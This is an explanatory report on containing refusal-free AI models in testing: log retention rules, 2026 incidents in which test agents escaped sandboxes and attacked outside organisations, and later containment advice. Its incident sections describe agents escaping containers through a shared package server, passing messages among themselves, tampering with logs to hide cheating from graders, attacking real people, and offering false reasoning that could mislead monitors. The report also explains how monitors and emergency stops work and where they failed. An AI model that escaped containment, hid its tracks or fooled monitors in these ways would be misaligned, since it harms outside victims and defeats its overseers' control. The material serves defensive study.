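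A strict egress gateway also makes it practical to record every packet that leaves. Cankaya describes an earlier US federal rule that required agencies at its highest logging tier to keep full copies of network traffic for 72 hours. Those copies would take up 324 terabytes for a busy 10 Gbit/s link, compared with 32 gigabytes for a link limited to 1 Mbit/s.

### Who has to keep logs, and for how long

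Several laws and standards deal with logs or incident records, but most apply to large developers, government agencies or particular uses of AI.

| Rule | Who it covers | What they must keep or report | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Companies that sell or use high-risk AI systems | Automatic event logs, for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Records of serious incidents, for at least five years | Published July 2025 |
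| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Incident reports, usually within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Incident reports | January 2027 |
| US federal logging memorandum | Most federal agencies, and companies that run systems for them | Security logs, searchable for six months and retrievable for twelve | May 2026, with later deadlines |
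| NIST's *Guide to Computer Security Log Management* | Nobody by itself | Suggests 3 to 12 months for high-impact systems | 2006 |

The AI Act's logging duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act requires automatic logs, but Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it does not prescribe cryptographic protection for them. It exempts models made solely for scientific research. It also exempts most testing before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A laboratory that tests an edited model in a closed sandbox would normally fall under these exemptions.

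The code of practice is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies to developers of the most capable models. An operator rarely becomes one of these developers by editing an existing model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its new developer only if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute, and abliteration uses far less. The Californian and New York laws also apply to companies that train frontier models, and neither sets a retention period for ordinary prompts or system logs.

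The federal memorandum is the most detailed of these rules, but it is less demanding than the one it replaced. Vought writes that keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" was neither feasible nor affordable for most agencies. His new minimum is unclear. An appendix requires logs to be searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, but a separate maturity scale requires both only at its top level. Agencies only have to reach the level below, which requires three months of searchable logs. They must reach it within 320 days after the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, publishes a reference design.

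The memorandum applies to systems that companies run on an agency's behalf, so it would bind a small contractor testing models for the government. It would also bind CAISI, which is part of NIST. After a suspected break-in, agencies must also give logs to CISA and the FBI on request. National security systems and certain defence and intelligence systems are exempt.

A small private operator who tests harmful models for its own research therefore usually has no legal duty to keep these logs for a fixed time. Its contracts may be stricter, especially those with clients or with a developer that supplied the model. Six months is still a sensible minimum because it matches both the AI Act and the federal requirement for searchable logs. The lock should last longer than 180 days, since six consecutive months have 181 to 184 days.

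### Personal data and dangerous text

Data protection law limits how long an operator may keep some of these records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and gives people a right, with exceptions, to have it erased. Write-once storage in compliance mode prevents erasure until the lock expires. This conflict is smaller in testing than in a public service, because test software generates most of the prompts. The operator can reduce it further by replacing names with codes and keeping the list that matches names to codes outside write-once storage.

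The operator can encrypt any remaining text before storing it and later destroy the key. The encrypted file still exists and its digest still fits the hash chain, but nobody can read it. This works only if the keys are independent of one another. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder, each event's key is calculated from a key for its batch, so anyone with the batch key can recalculate a deleted event key. They recommend destroying or replacing the batch key, but batch keys are calculated from a master secret, and anyone who keeps that secret can recalculate them. Using a separate random key for each client or test avoids the problem.

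Destroying a key may not satisfy the law, depending on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can be linked to a person, according to Bindschaedler and colleagues. The GDPR normally gives an organisation one month to act on an erasure request, but AWS by default waits 30 days before deleting a key, and deletion can take up to 24 hours more, so the wait can use up the whole month. A seven-day wait makes the deadline easier to meet but leaves less time to notice and cancel a deletion scheduled by a saboteur. The operator could use the seven-day wait for the keys of individual tests and the longest wait for any key that protects the whole log store.

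After 180 days, the log store in the running example holds 199 gigabytes of text from a model that refuses nothing, and that text may include working attack code. Anyone who stole the logs could use the code without the model or a GPU. Storing the text may also breach the provider's terms. AWS requires customers' content to comply with its policies and may suspend an account for a material breach, so an operator should ask the provider for written permission before the first test.

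Access control reduces the danger. Bindschaedler and colleagues store a short record of each event, with its number, time, tool and digest, separately from the full text. Staff who watch for alarms can work from the short records, and only a named investigator with a reason to read the encrypted full text can open it. At the top level of Vought's scale, administrators grant access only when someone needs it, and disposing of old logs requires two approvals. The operator should also record every time someone reads the logs.

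These measures fit poorly with the demand for searchable logs. Vought defines a searchable log as one that analysts can use immediately, without preparation. This usually means keeping a readable copy in an analysis tool for months. Destroying the key does not erase that copy or any copy an investigator has saved. The operator can keep fewer readable copies by indexing only the short records and decrypting individual texts when an investigation needs them.

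## What the incidents of 2026 show about these controls

In 2026 several organisations had to use their logs to find out what their own models had done to outsiders. The three best-documented cases happened during cybersecurity tests in which the testers had switched off safeguards that normally come with the model. An operator who hosts a model without refusals works under much the same conditions.

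### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on how its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had planned to run each test or training task in its own container and to control network traffic separately from the container. Some workloads were to have no internet access. Containers that needed software packages fetched them from Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted on its research network, instead of contacting public sites. Artifactory was a shared service, and many sandboxes used the same login.

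| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents on Artifactory |
| 26 May | Agents relay traffic to outside hosts through Artifactory for the first time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports a port sweep, a systematic search for open network services. On-call staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | An outage alert leads responders to an administrator-level break-in on Artifactory, and they take the server offline |
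| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume with a rebuilt Artifactory |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 UTC reports unusual account activity connected with Artifactory. Responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that links its agents to Hugging Face's intrusion and begins wider containment |

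On 9 July an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to contact the internet, but OpenAI's outbound rules blocked the direct connection. The rules still worked after the agent controlled that machine, so OpenAI was probably enforcing them somewhere else, as it should with a second layer. The agent then got out through Artifactory, using the same kind of chain as in the earlier example of a network with five machines.

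Repairing the shared service closed the path only briefly. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory, removed the shared login from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable functions. Three early attempts to escape through the new server failed. Less than 47 hours after it came online, agents reached an outside website, and they went on to exploit previously unknown flaws. Patching fixed particular flaws but left the connection in place, and a capable model had time to look for more flaws. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from that environment.

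The container boundary also failed on 19 July, when agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to take over the machine beneath a container. They then gained administrator rights over a group of OpenAI's own machines. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They could also change the network boundary, and created public entry points in OpenAI's cloud account that could have exposed internal machines to the internet.

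Detection was slow even though OpenAI received several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet against the rules. The port-sweep alert followed a month later, and the outage a week after that. The decisive alert came 54 days after the first relay and about eight days after the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's data. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages in early July. Staff investigated the port sweep, found its source and decided that the test could go on, so more sensors would not necessarily have helped them.

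The decisive alert concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, not the attack on Hugging Face, and came six days after the intrusion had ended. By then, Hugging Face had found the intrusion on its own and disclosed it. If the agents had left OpenAI's infrastructure alone, OpenAI might have learned of its part only from Hugging Face.

### What OpenAI's records established

Once investigators knew what to look for, the records were good enough for OpenAI to date dozens of events to the minute and trace most of the activity to an internal research model, with a smaller part by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI and Hugging Face established the link between them by comparing evidence, because each held only part of it. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.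 Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation.

The volume of evidence was itself a problem. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) puts the number of recovered agent actions at about 17,600. Willison's (2026) summary of Hugging Face's reconstruction describes five days of activity, which works out to an average of one action every 25 seconds. Hugging Face's team lists the amount of evidence that defenders must interpret among the problems that AI agents make worse. An operator who intends to have one person read the logs after an incident should plan for better search tools or more people.

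OpenAI found that the agents also sometimes tried to erase or alter outputs and message logs, apparently to hide cheating from the automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that graders and monitors ultimately read. This is the best evidence from 2026 for keeping records where code in the sandbox cannot reach them. But it covers only the attempts OpenAI found, and there was little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers, who might have been harder to fool.

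Some of OpenAI's reassurances rest on finding no evidence that something happened, which is reliable only if the logs are complete. For example, agents planted an altered container image in Artifactory, and OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran it. Agents had administrator control of Artifactory for part of that month, so Artifactory's own records are weaker evidence here than records from the machines that would have run the image.

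OpenAI also claims that its present monitoring, which checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this claim in hindsight and gives no false alarm rate. A monitor that paged staff about every suspicious run would also have caught this one, but staff would soon stop answering its pages. A correct page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the run, and the staff on call on 27 June did not stop it.

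### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked two simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not need to find a way out. Virtual machines separated them from AISI's internal systems, and the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity were off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including some against real people. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

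No agent escaped its virtual machine, but none tried to, so the incidents provide little evidence of how secure the virtual machines were. The failure lay in AISI's decision to allow open internet access, which it had judged acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as newer ones became more capable. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary.

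There were no egress rules to stop the agents, so the last safeguard was other people's caution. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer refused, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, which limited what it could do. AISI found no resulting harm but says the margin was narrow in several cases.

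The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub. The detection was partly luck, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and an agent that had kept to ordinary web connections might have gone unnoticed for longer. According to Willison's description of a timeline in AISI's technical report, the most serious sequence lasted over 34.5 hours, which would have given a live monitor plenty of time to intervene.

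AISI took much longer to detect the activity than to stop it. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, and within an hour they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. Finding and fixing the causes took far longer. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could not resume most evaluation until around 1 October.

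### What a transcript can show about intent

AISI had transcripts of all 122 runs. It reviewed them with automated scans and expert readers to count the actions, assign each to a run and work out whom to contact. It could not tell from the transcripts whether the agent knew that its targets were real.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put the model into simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models and warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. A reviewer who reads "this person is simulated" in the visible reasoning may close the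 case even though the network record shows a connection to a real company. Visible reasoning is useful for finding suspicious runs, but reviewers should not clear a run on that basis alone.

The transcripts also let Anthropic replay the decision to attack. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic restarted several models from the same point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of its replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, so the attack was typical of this model, at least from that point on. This experiment requires everything the model had received up to then, including tool results, so an operator who logs only outputs could not run it.

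### Anthropic

Anthropic found its own breaches only after OpenAI disclosed one on 21 July. Two days later, it began reviewing stored test runs of its Claude models. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs and found three breaches, which involved six runs and three models.

The tests were supposed to take place in simulated networks built by a company called Irregular, and the prompts told the models that they had no internet access. In fact, the machines were connected to the internet, with no egress control in between. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that neither it nor Irregular had been aware of the misconfiguration. Telling the models they had no access may have made things worse, since a model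 that believes it is in a closed simulation has a reason to treat everything it finds as a permitted target.

The consequences differed between the models:

- Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Over four runs it obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the public registry removed it, about an hour later.
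- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 outside targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the system was real.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular stopped any of these attacks while they were happening. The registry's security system ended the second, and the model's judgement ended the third. An operator who has edited out a model's refusals has less reason to rely on that judgement.

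The oldest breach dated from April, so at least twelve weeks passed before Anthropic noticed. The evidence was in storage throughout, but nobody had searched it for signs of internet access. Once the review began, the search was quick. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its cyber tests the day the review began, had identified all three breaches by 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. Two of them had not known about the breaches, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it went public.

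Random sampling would have been a poor substitute for a full search. Only six of the 141,006 runs were bad, or one in 23,500. A reviewer would have had to read about 54% of the transcripts, or about 75,500, to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one of the six. Sampling works well for catching someone who leaks data in every hundredth reply, but not for catching rare events that each do damage. To catch those, the operator has to search every record by machine for simple signs, such as an outside address, and have people read the matches.

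Anthropic later did this on a much larger scale. It says it scanned transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. Four incidents were known by then, all in tests that Irregular had built. The scan found these four again and no others of similar or worse severity. The earlier review had either missed the fourth incident or not covered it, so the newer result also calls for some caution. Claude may also share some of the blind spots of the models it was checking, because they belong to the same family.

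A test from inside the machines would have taken less work than any of these searches. One attempt to contact a server that Anthropic controlled would have shown in seconds that the environment could connect to outside servers. When a partner builds the environment, the organisation that supplies the model should run this test itself, since each side may have left the connection open, thinking the other had closed it.

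### Other cases

Meta also said that one of its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, Axios reports. Kumari names the model as Muse Spark. The OpenAI agent that reached an outside chatbot through DNS lookups did so on 20 September, two months after OpenAI had begun to contain the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had already been tightening its outbound rules by then, which is a good reason not to treat any list of closed routes as complete.

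### The cases compared

| | OpenAI | UK AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended isolation | Containers with controlled network access and a shared package service | Virtual machines with open internet access | Simulated networks without internet access |
| What held | The block on direct connections | The virtual machines, which no agent attacked | No network control |
| What failed | The package service, then the container boundary | The decision to allow open access without live monitoring | The partner's network configuration |
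| Who noticed | Hugging Face, and separately OpenAI's security monitoring | AISI's general security monitoring | Anthropic, in a review of stored runs |
| Time to notice | 54 days from the first relay, 8 from the first leak at Hugging Face | About 3 days | At least 12 weeks |
| Time to stop | 5.5 hours before responders began stopping runs | Within an hour | Same day the review began |
| What the records established | A timeline to the minute, the models involved, the link to Hugging Face | 19 actions in 10 runs, but not what the model believed | Three breaches in six runs, later a fourth |

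In all of these cases, the agents reached the internet through a connection that somebody had allowed, forgotten or not counted, rather than by breaking out of a virtual machine. A microVM is still needed, since OpenAI's agents escaped from containers and then did considerable damage inside the company. But an operator with a week to prepare should probably spend the first days on the list of connections.

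Agents in separate sandboxes also passed information to each other through services outside the sandboxes. OpenAI's agents left each other messages and tools on Artifactory. On 19 July, agents in another run recovered signing-key material that earlier agents had left there and used it to regain administrator access. On the open internet, one of AISI's agents left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Destroying a sandbox after each task does not remove what its agents have left elsewhere, so between runs an operator has to clear or replace every place that a sandbox can write to. The operator should also treat a shared service with write access as a connection between all the sandboxes that use it.

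Trouble was more common when a task was impossible or seemed so. No model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents also used the board more when OpenAI let them reason for longer. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. Both findings come from observation, not from an experiment that varied only the difficulty. Still, run length is easy to monitor, and it is worth checking any run that has gone on much longer than a successful one usually takes, and perhaps setting a hard limit.

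The delays also weaken the argument that a rate limit gives a security team time to notice a theft. Anthropic's oldest breach went unnoticed for at least 84 days, in which time a 1 Mbit/s link could carry about 900 gigabytes of the running example's weights. A steady transfer is easier to detect than a handful of odd requests, but only if the operator has set an alarm for total volume as well as speed.

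### How far this evidence reaches

Most of the evidence about these incidents comes from the organisations whose controls failed. They know the systems best, but they also choose how to describe the failure. Hamit reports that Anthropic called its case closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of the model's alignment, while OpenAI described its own as an outlier that needed a rare combination of events. The OpenAI case has the most outside evidence. Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from the victim's side, the security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research assessed the agents' behaviour. Readers have to rely mainly on Anthropic for the count of breaches in its stored runs.

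The cases are also not fully independent. All four of Anthropic's incidents came from one partner's tests, and CyberScoop reports that OpenAI acknowledged recent incident reports from AISI and Irregular. A few testing companies serve several developers, so one bad configuration can produce several entries in a list like this.

The known cases are a minimum and cannot be used to estimate a general rate, because there is reason to think that others went undetected. Two of the organisations that Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing, and Anthropic might not have looked without OpenAI's announcement. Agents took unsanctioned action in 8% of AISI's runs, but Anthropic found breaches in only 0.004% of the runs it reviewed. These rates are hard to compare because they use different definitions, and because AISI gave agents hard tasks and open internet access in every run.

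The three main cases provide strong evidence about containing a model's actions. They provide almost no evidence about confidential computing, verification of replies or protection from the host's administrators, because none involved theft of the weights, a hostile tenant or a dishonest provider. The organisations were also large, with bulk stores of transcripts, staff on call and money for outside investigators. A small operator on rented GPUs may have none of these, and would be less likely to notice a similar incident or publish an account of it.

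One part of the Hugging Face incident comes closest to the situation of a tenant renting GPUs. A customer of Modal, a company that rents out cloud computing, had left a security-testing application open to the internet without a login. OpenAI's agents took full control of the application's container and used it to relay five days of attacks on Hugging Face. Modal says that its platform and its isolation between customers held, but this did not stop the agents from using the customer's unprotected application.

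## What operators and government agencies now recommend

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the Australian government and several hundred scientists published advice on containing AI models during tests. None of it is legally binding. AISI explains in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to impose requirements on developers, although best practice could later inform formal standards.

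### Four sets of recommendations

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's agency for signals intelligence and cyber security, published *Securing AI testing environments* on 12 November. It covers tests of a model's cyber capabilities, especially those in which the model can run code or use credentials and networks, or in which testers have reduced its safeguards. An operator testing a model without refusals fits this description, and the intended readers include small businesses. ASD's summary names no co-publishers. By contrast, A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) lists agencies from five countries behind a companion guide on AI agents. ASD recommends four main actions:

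- Work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access.
- Limit permissions, and use short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly.
- Test the emergency shutdown, and make sure that staff can isolate systems or stop a test.
- Fix vulnerabilities, and apply the lessons of incidents and earlier tests to later ones.

ASD also advises against relying only on prompts or on safeguards built into the model.

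AISI committed to three changes before resuming its highest-risk tests: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs the tests and their environments. It made the changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber security agency. On 1 October, 65 days after noticing its incident, AISI announced that it could resume most evaluations. It described the changes as the first phase of continuing work.

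OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for code that a model writes, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). It also wants several barriers between risky work and the internet, so that breaching one is not enough to get out. It plans to have its models attack these barriers continuously to find weaknesses. Its November post adds virtual machines and frontier training without live internet access.

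The scientists published an open letter on 13 October. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* counted more than 200 signatories that day, and the Greek publication Infocom later counted 499, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* quotes the letter's recommendation that organisations "initially default to air gapping cyber-capable models", which means disconnecting them from outside networks. The signatories also want an international body to set standards for safer forms of access. Organisations would have to report containment failures to this body, which would eventually publish them.

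The table compares the main recommendations. A dash means that the subject is not one of the main points.

| | ASD | AISI | OpenAI | Scientists' letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Limited by the needs of the test | Tighter controls | No live access in frontier training | None at first |
| Isolation of code | Controlled test environment | Redesigned environments | Stronger sandboxes, virtual machines | "High-assurance" containment |
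| Permissions | Few, with short-lived credentials | – | Fewer standing privileges | Weighed against how unpredictable the model is |
| Monitoring | Monitoring and human oversight | Real-time | Automated, with an alert within 30 minutes | – |
| Shutdown | Tested in advance | – | Pause unless staff dismiss the alert within 30 minutes | – |
| Search for weaknesses | Threat modelling before tests, lessons afterwards | Review of test design | Continuous simulated attacks | More research on containment |
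| Incidents | Response plan | – | Response and disclosure plan | Reports to an international body, later public |

### Permissions and the design of the test

Short-lived credentials are useful because the organisations in the 2026 incidents took days or even months to notice what had happened. If a token expires after an hour, a thief has at most an hour to use it, even if nobody notices the theft. An hour is still enough time to delete a database, so the token also needs narrow permissions.

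In earlier advice, ASD (2026) recommends giving agents more autonomy only as confidence in the controls grows. An operator could begin with short runs that have no network access or credentials, read the records, and then extend the runs or add permissions. Making these changes one at a time makes the cause of any problem easier to find.

AISI's review of test design matters because trouble was more common in the 2026 incidents when a task seemed impossible. Before a run, an operator can check without special hardware that each task can be solved inside the sandbox.

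OpenAI's requirement for stronger isolation also covers software that could be compromised while processing a model's output. In the running example, this includes the harness, because it reads every reply. The harness should therefore run in its own virtual machine on the request gateway. If it shared one with the program that writes the log, a malicious reply that exploited a bug in the harness might also reach the records.

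### Alerts and shutdown

OpenAI's detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power. The investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or destruction. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a detection. If the monitoring system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity.

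This rule is useful because it requires staff to pause a test when they are in doubt. Finding the source of an alert does not make it a false alarm, so under the new rule OpenAI's staff should have paused the test that caused June's port sweep, provided the monitor had rated the sweep as serious.

Up to an hour can pass between detection and the pause. The table shows how much the running example could produce or send in that time.

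| Time before the stop | Output of 64 sessions | Data over a 1 Mbit/s link | Data over a 10 Gbit/s link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 112,000 tokens | 4.4 megabytes | 44 gigabytes |
| 30 minutes | 5.8 million tokens | 225 megabytes | All the weights |
| One hour | 11.5 million tokens | 450 megabytes | All the weights |

A half-hour discussion is reasonable when the evidence is ambiguous, such as a strange passage in the model's reasoning, but a connection to an unapproved outside address is clear enough that the stop should be automatic. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule, and its systems stop the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

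The 35 seconds come from Control Room, the system OpenAI uses to stop research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job requests an identification number from Control Room.
2. The job sends this number with every request for model output.
3. The inference software asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitor decides to stop the job, Control Room marks it as terminated and refuses its later requests.

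The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the system caches recent answers to handle the number of requests. OpenAI put the check in the inference software because research jobs change too often for anyone to rely on the code in each one. If Control Room fails, no job receives output.

A small operator can copy this design at the request gateway, which already handles every prompt. The running example has only about 11 requests a second, so the gateway can check a list of stopped sessions on every request instead of reusing saved results. A stop then takes effect at the session's next request. The gateway should also cut off any reply in progress.

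Stopping the model's output does not stop a program already running in the sandbox, so a complete emergency stop also has to close the egress gateway, block the sandbox's host in the provider's network, revoke the test's credentials and pause the microVMs. Pausing the microVMs is better than deleting them because their memory may contain evidence. The operator should time the whole sequence in a rehearsal, including how long the provider takes to apply a new network rule.

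OpenAI's monitoring relies partly on the model's written reasoning, which can mislead reviewers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI designs its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning. An operator who downloads someone else's weights can't control how the model was trained, which is another reason to rely more on commands and network records than on the model's reasoning.

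### Disconnection and realistic testing

Strictly, an air gap is a physical separation from other networks. dpa-AFX's definition also includes logical separation, in which the cables remain but rules block the traffic. A rented server can only be separated logically, because the tenant has to reach it over a network. The closest equivalent to an air gap is a server that cannot open outbound connections and accepts one encrypted connection from the request gateway. The model's replies still leave through that connection.

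The main argument against disconnecting models from the internet is that real attackers have access to it. AISI originally gave its agents internet access to match the tools an attacker would have. A disconnected model cannot read about a newly discovered vulnerability or download a tool that turns out to be necessary, so its score may be too low. This error is serious because others may use the score to decide how carefully to handle the model.

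Internet access can also invalidate a result by inflating the score. Infocom reports that Kimi K3 bypassed the restrictions of a sandbox based on AISI's testing framework and copied evaluation answers from GitHub. A score obtained this way measures how well the model can find answers rather than solve the tasks.

OpenAI's alternative to live web access is a copy of part of the internet. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l’AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti* describes an internal search index, stored web pages and a message board, which agents can use without reaching outside systems. The article adds that browsing the live web helps develop agents' capabilities, so the copy is a compromise. A small operator could build a much simpler version from package files, software manuals and public descriptions of vulnerabilities.

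The copy has to be complete before the test begins, because a live cache that fetches missing files on demand would have the same weakness as the package cache that OpenAI hosted in July.

| Arrangement | Cost to the test | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|
| No network and no reference material | The score may be much too low | The model's replies |
| Fixed offline copy | Staff have to build it, and useful material may be missing or old | The replies, and anything harmful in the copied files |
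| Live cache | Low, if the cache covers what the task needs | The cache's own internet connection |
| Approved sites, case by case | Reviews take time, and some tasks stop for lack of a site | Misuse of the approved sites |
| Open internet | The model may copy answers instead of solving the task | Anyone on the internet |

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. The scientists ask for disconnection at first and want the proposed body to develop standards for wider access. In August, OpenAI reviewed each of its research workloads individually before deciding whether that workload could resume. The two sides still differ on what should happen before such a review. The letter's signatories would keep the model offline until someone shows that access is safe, whereas testers who need realistic results have a reason to connect it sooner under controls.

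Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who did not sign, attributes the incidents mainly to engineering failures, according to The Standard's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. His argument is about how dangerous AI is in general, and it does little to weaken the case for disconnection, which is itself an engineering measure. The signatories partly agree with him, calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" in a passage quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. One signatory, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, likewise says in Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) that disconnecting the test environment and reducing permissions could have prevented some of the breaches.

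For a small operator, a fixed offline copy is the best default, because few small teams can watch a connected agent all the time. The operator can estimate how much working offline lowers scores by running a sample of tasks twice, once with a small collection of reference material and once with a much larger one. If the scores hardly differ, live access would probably add little. If they are much higher with the larger collection, the operator should report the offline score as a minimum.

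### An operator with one rented eight-GPU server

The table applies the advice to the running example. It assumes the operator also rents a cheap machine without GPUs for the tool sandboxes, so that the model's code does not run on the machine that holds the weights.

| Recommendation | Can the operator follow it as written? | What the provider must supply | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Yes | A description of its network and shared services | Before the test |
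| Short-lived credentials | Yes | Temporary credentials for cloud accounts | Before the test |
| Virtual machines for the model's code | Yes, on the second machine | A physical server or nested virtualisation | Before the test |
| No way out after a single break-in | Only with the provider's help | Outbound rules outside the rented machine | Before the test, and after each change |
| Disconnection from the internet | Logically, not physically | The same outbound rules | To stage files |
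| Real-time monitoring | Partly | Traffic records, if it offers them | To handle alerts |
| A 30-minute decision on each serious alert | No, unless someone is always on call | Nothing | Around the clock |
| Tested emergency shutdown | Yes | A quick way to block traffic | A regular rehearsal |
| Continuous simulated attacks | Partly | Permission to attack the operator's own machines | To fix what the attacks find |
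| Reports to an international body | No, because the body does not exist | A contact for incidents | After an incident |

The outbound rules are the most important item that the operator cannot supply alone. Some providers offer none, so the operator should give these rules more weight than price when choosing a machine for the sandboxes.

The server could not run full monitoring of the kind OpenAI describes alongside the example's model. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference computing power being monitored, equivalent to 1.6 of the server's eight GPUs. The model does not leave that much capacity free, so the operator would have to rent another machine for the monitor, and that machine would receive all the dangerous text.

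Detectors that read a model's internal activity are also hard to build. The operator has the weights and can therefore access this activity, but someone has to train the detectors on examples of good and bad behaviour. Abliteration changes the model's internal patterns, so a detector made for the original may not work on the edited version. A small operator will usually benefit more from simple rules on commands and connections, which need no GPU.

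The 30-minute rule is the hardest to follow because of the staff it needs. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, before counting holidays and illness. An on-call rota needs fewer people, but someone who has just woken up may need much of the half hour to understand the alert.

A small operator can pause the test automatically on every serious alert and have a person decide later whether to resume. A false alarm at 2 a.m. leaves the server idle until morning, which wastes rental money but harms nobody, and the operator doesn't need night staff to review alerts. OpenAI has less freedom to do this because a pause can hold up a large training run. A small operator still needs someone whom the provider or a victim can reach at night, because an automatic pause works only if the monitor detects the problem.

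### How strong the evidence is

This advice is informed judgement, backed by few published measurements of how well it works. AISI and OpenAI know from experience how their own controls failed, so their advice is credible on those failures but weaker on problems they did not have, such as a dishonest provider. The agreement between the four sets of advice is also weaker evidence than it seems, because several were written in response to the same few incidents. The letter's 499 signatures show that many experts find disconnection sensible, but they do not measure its effect.

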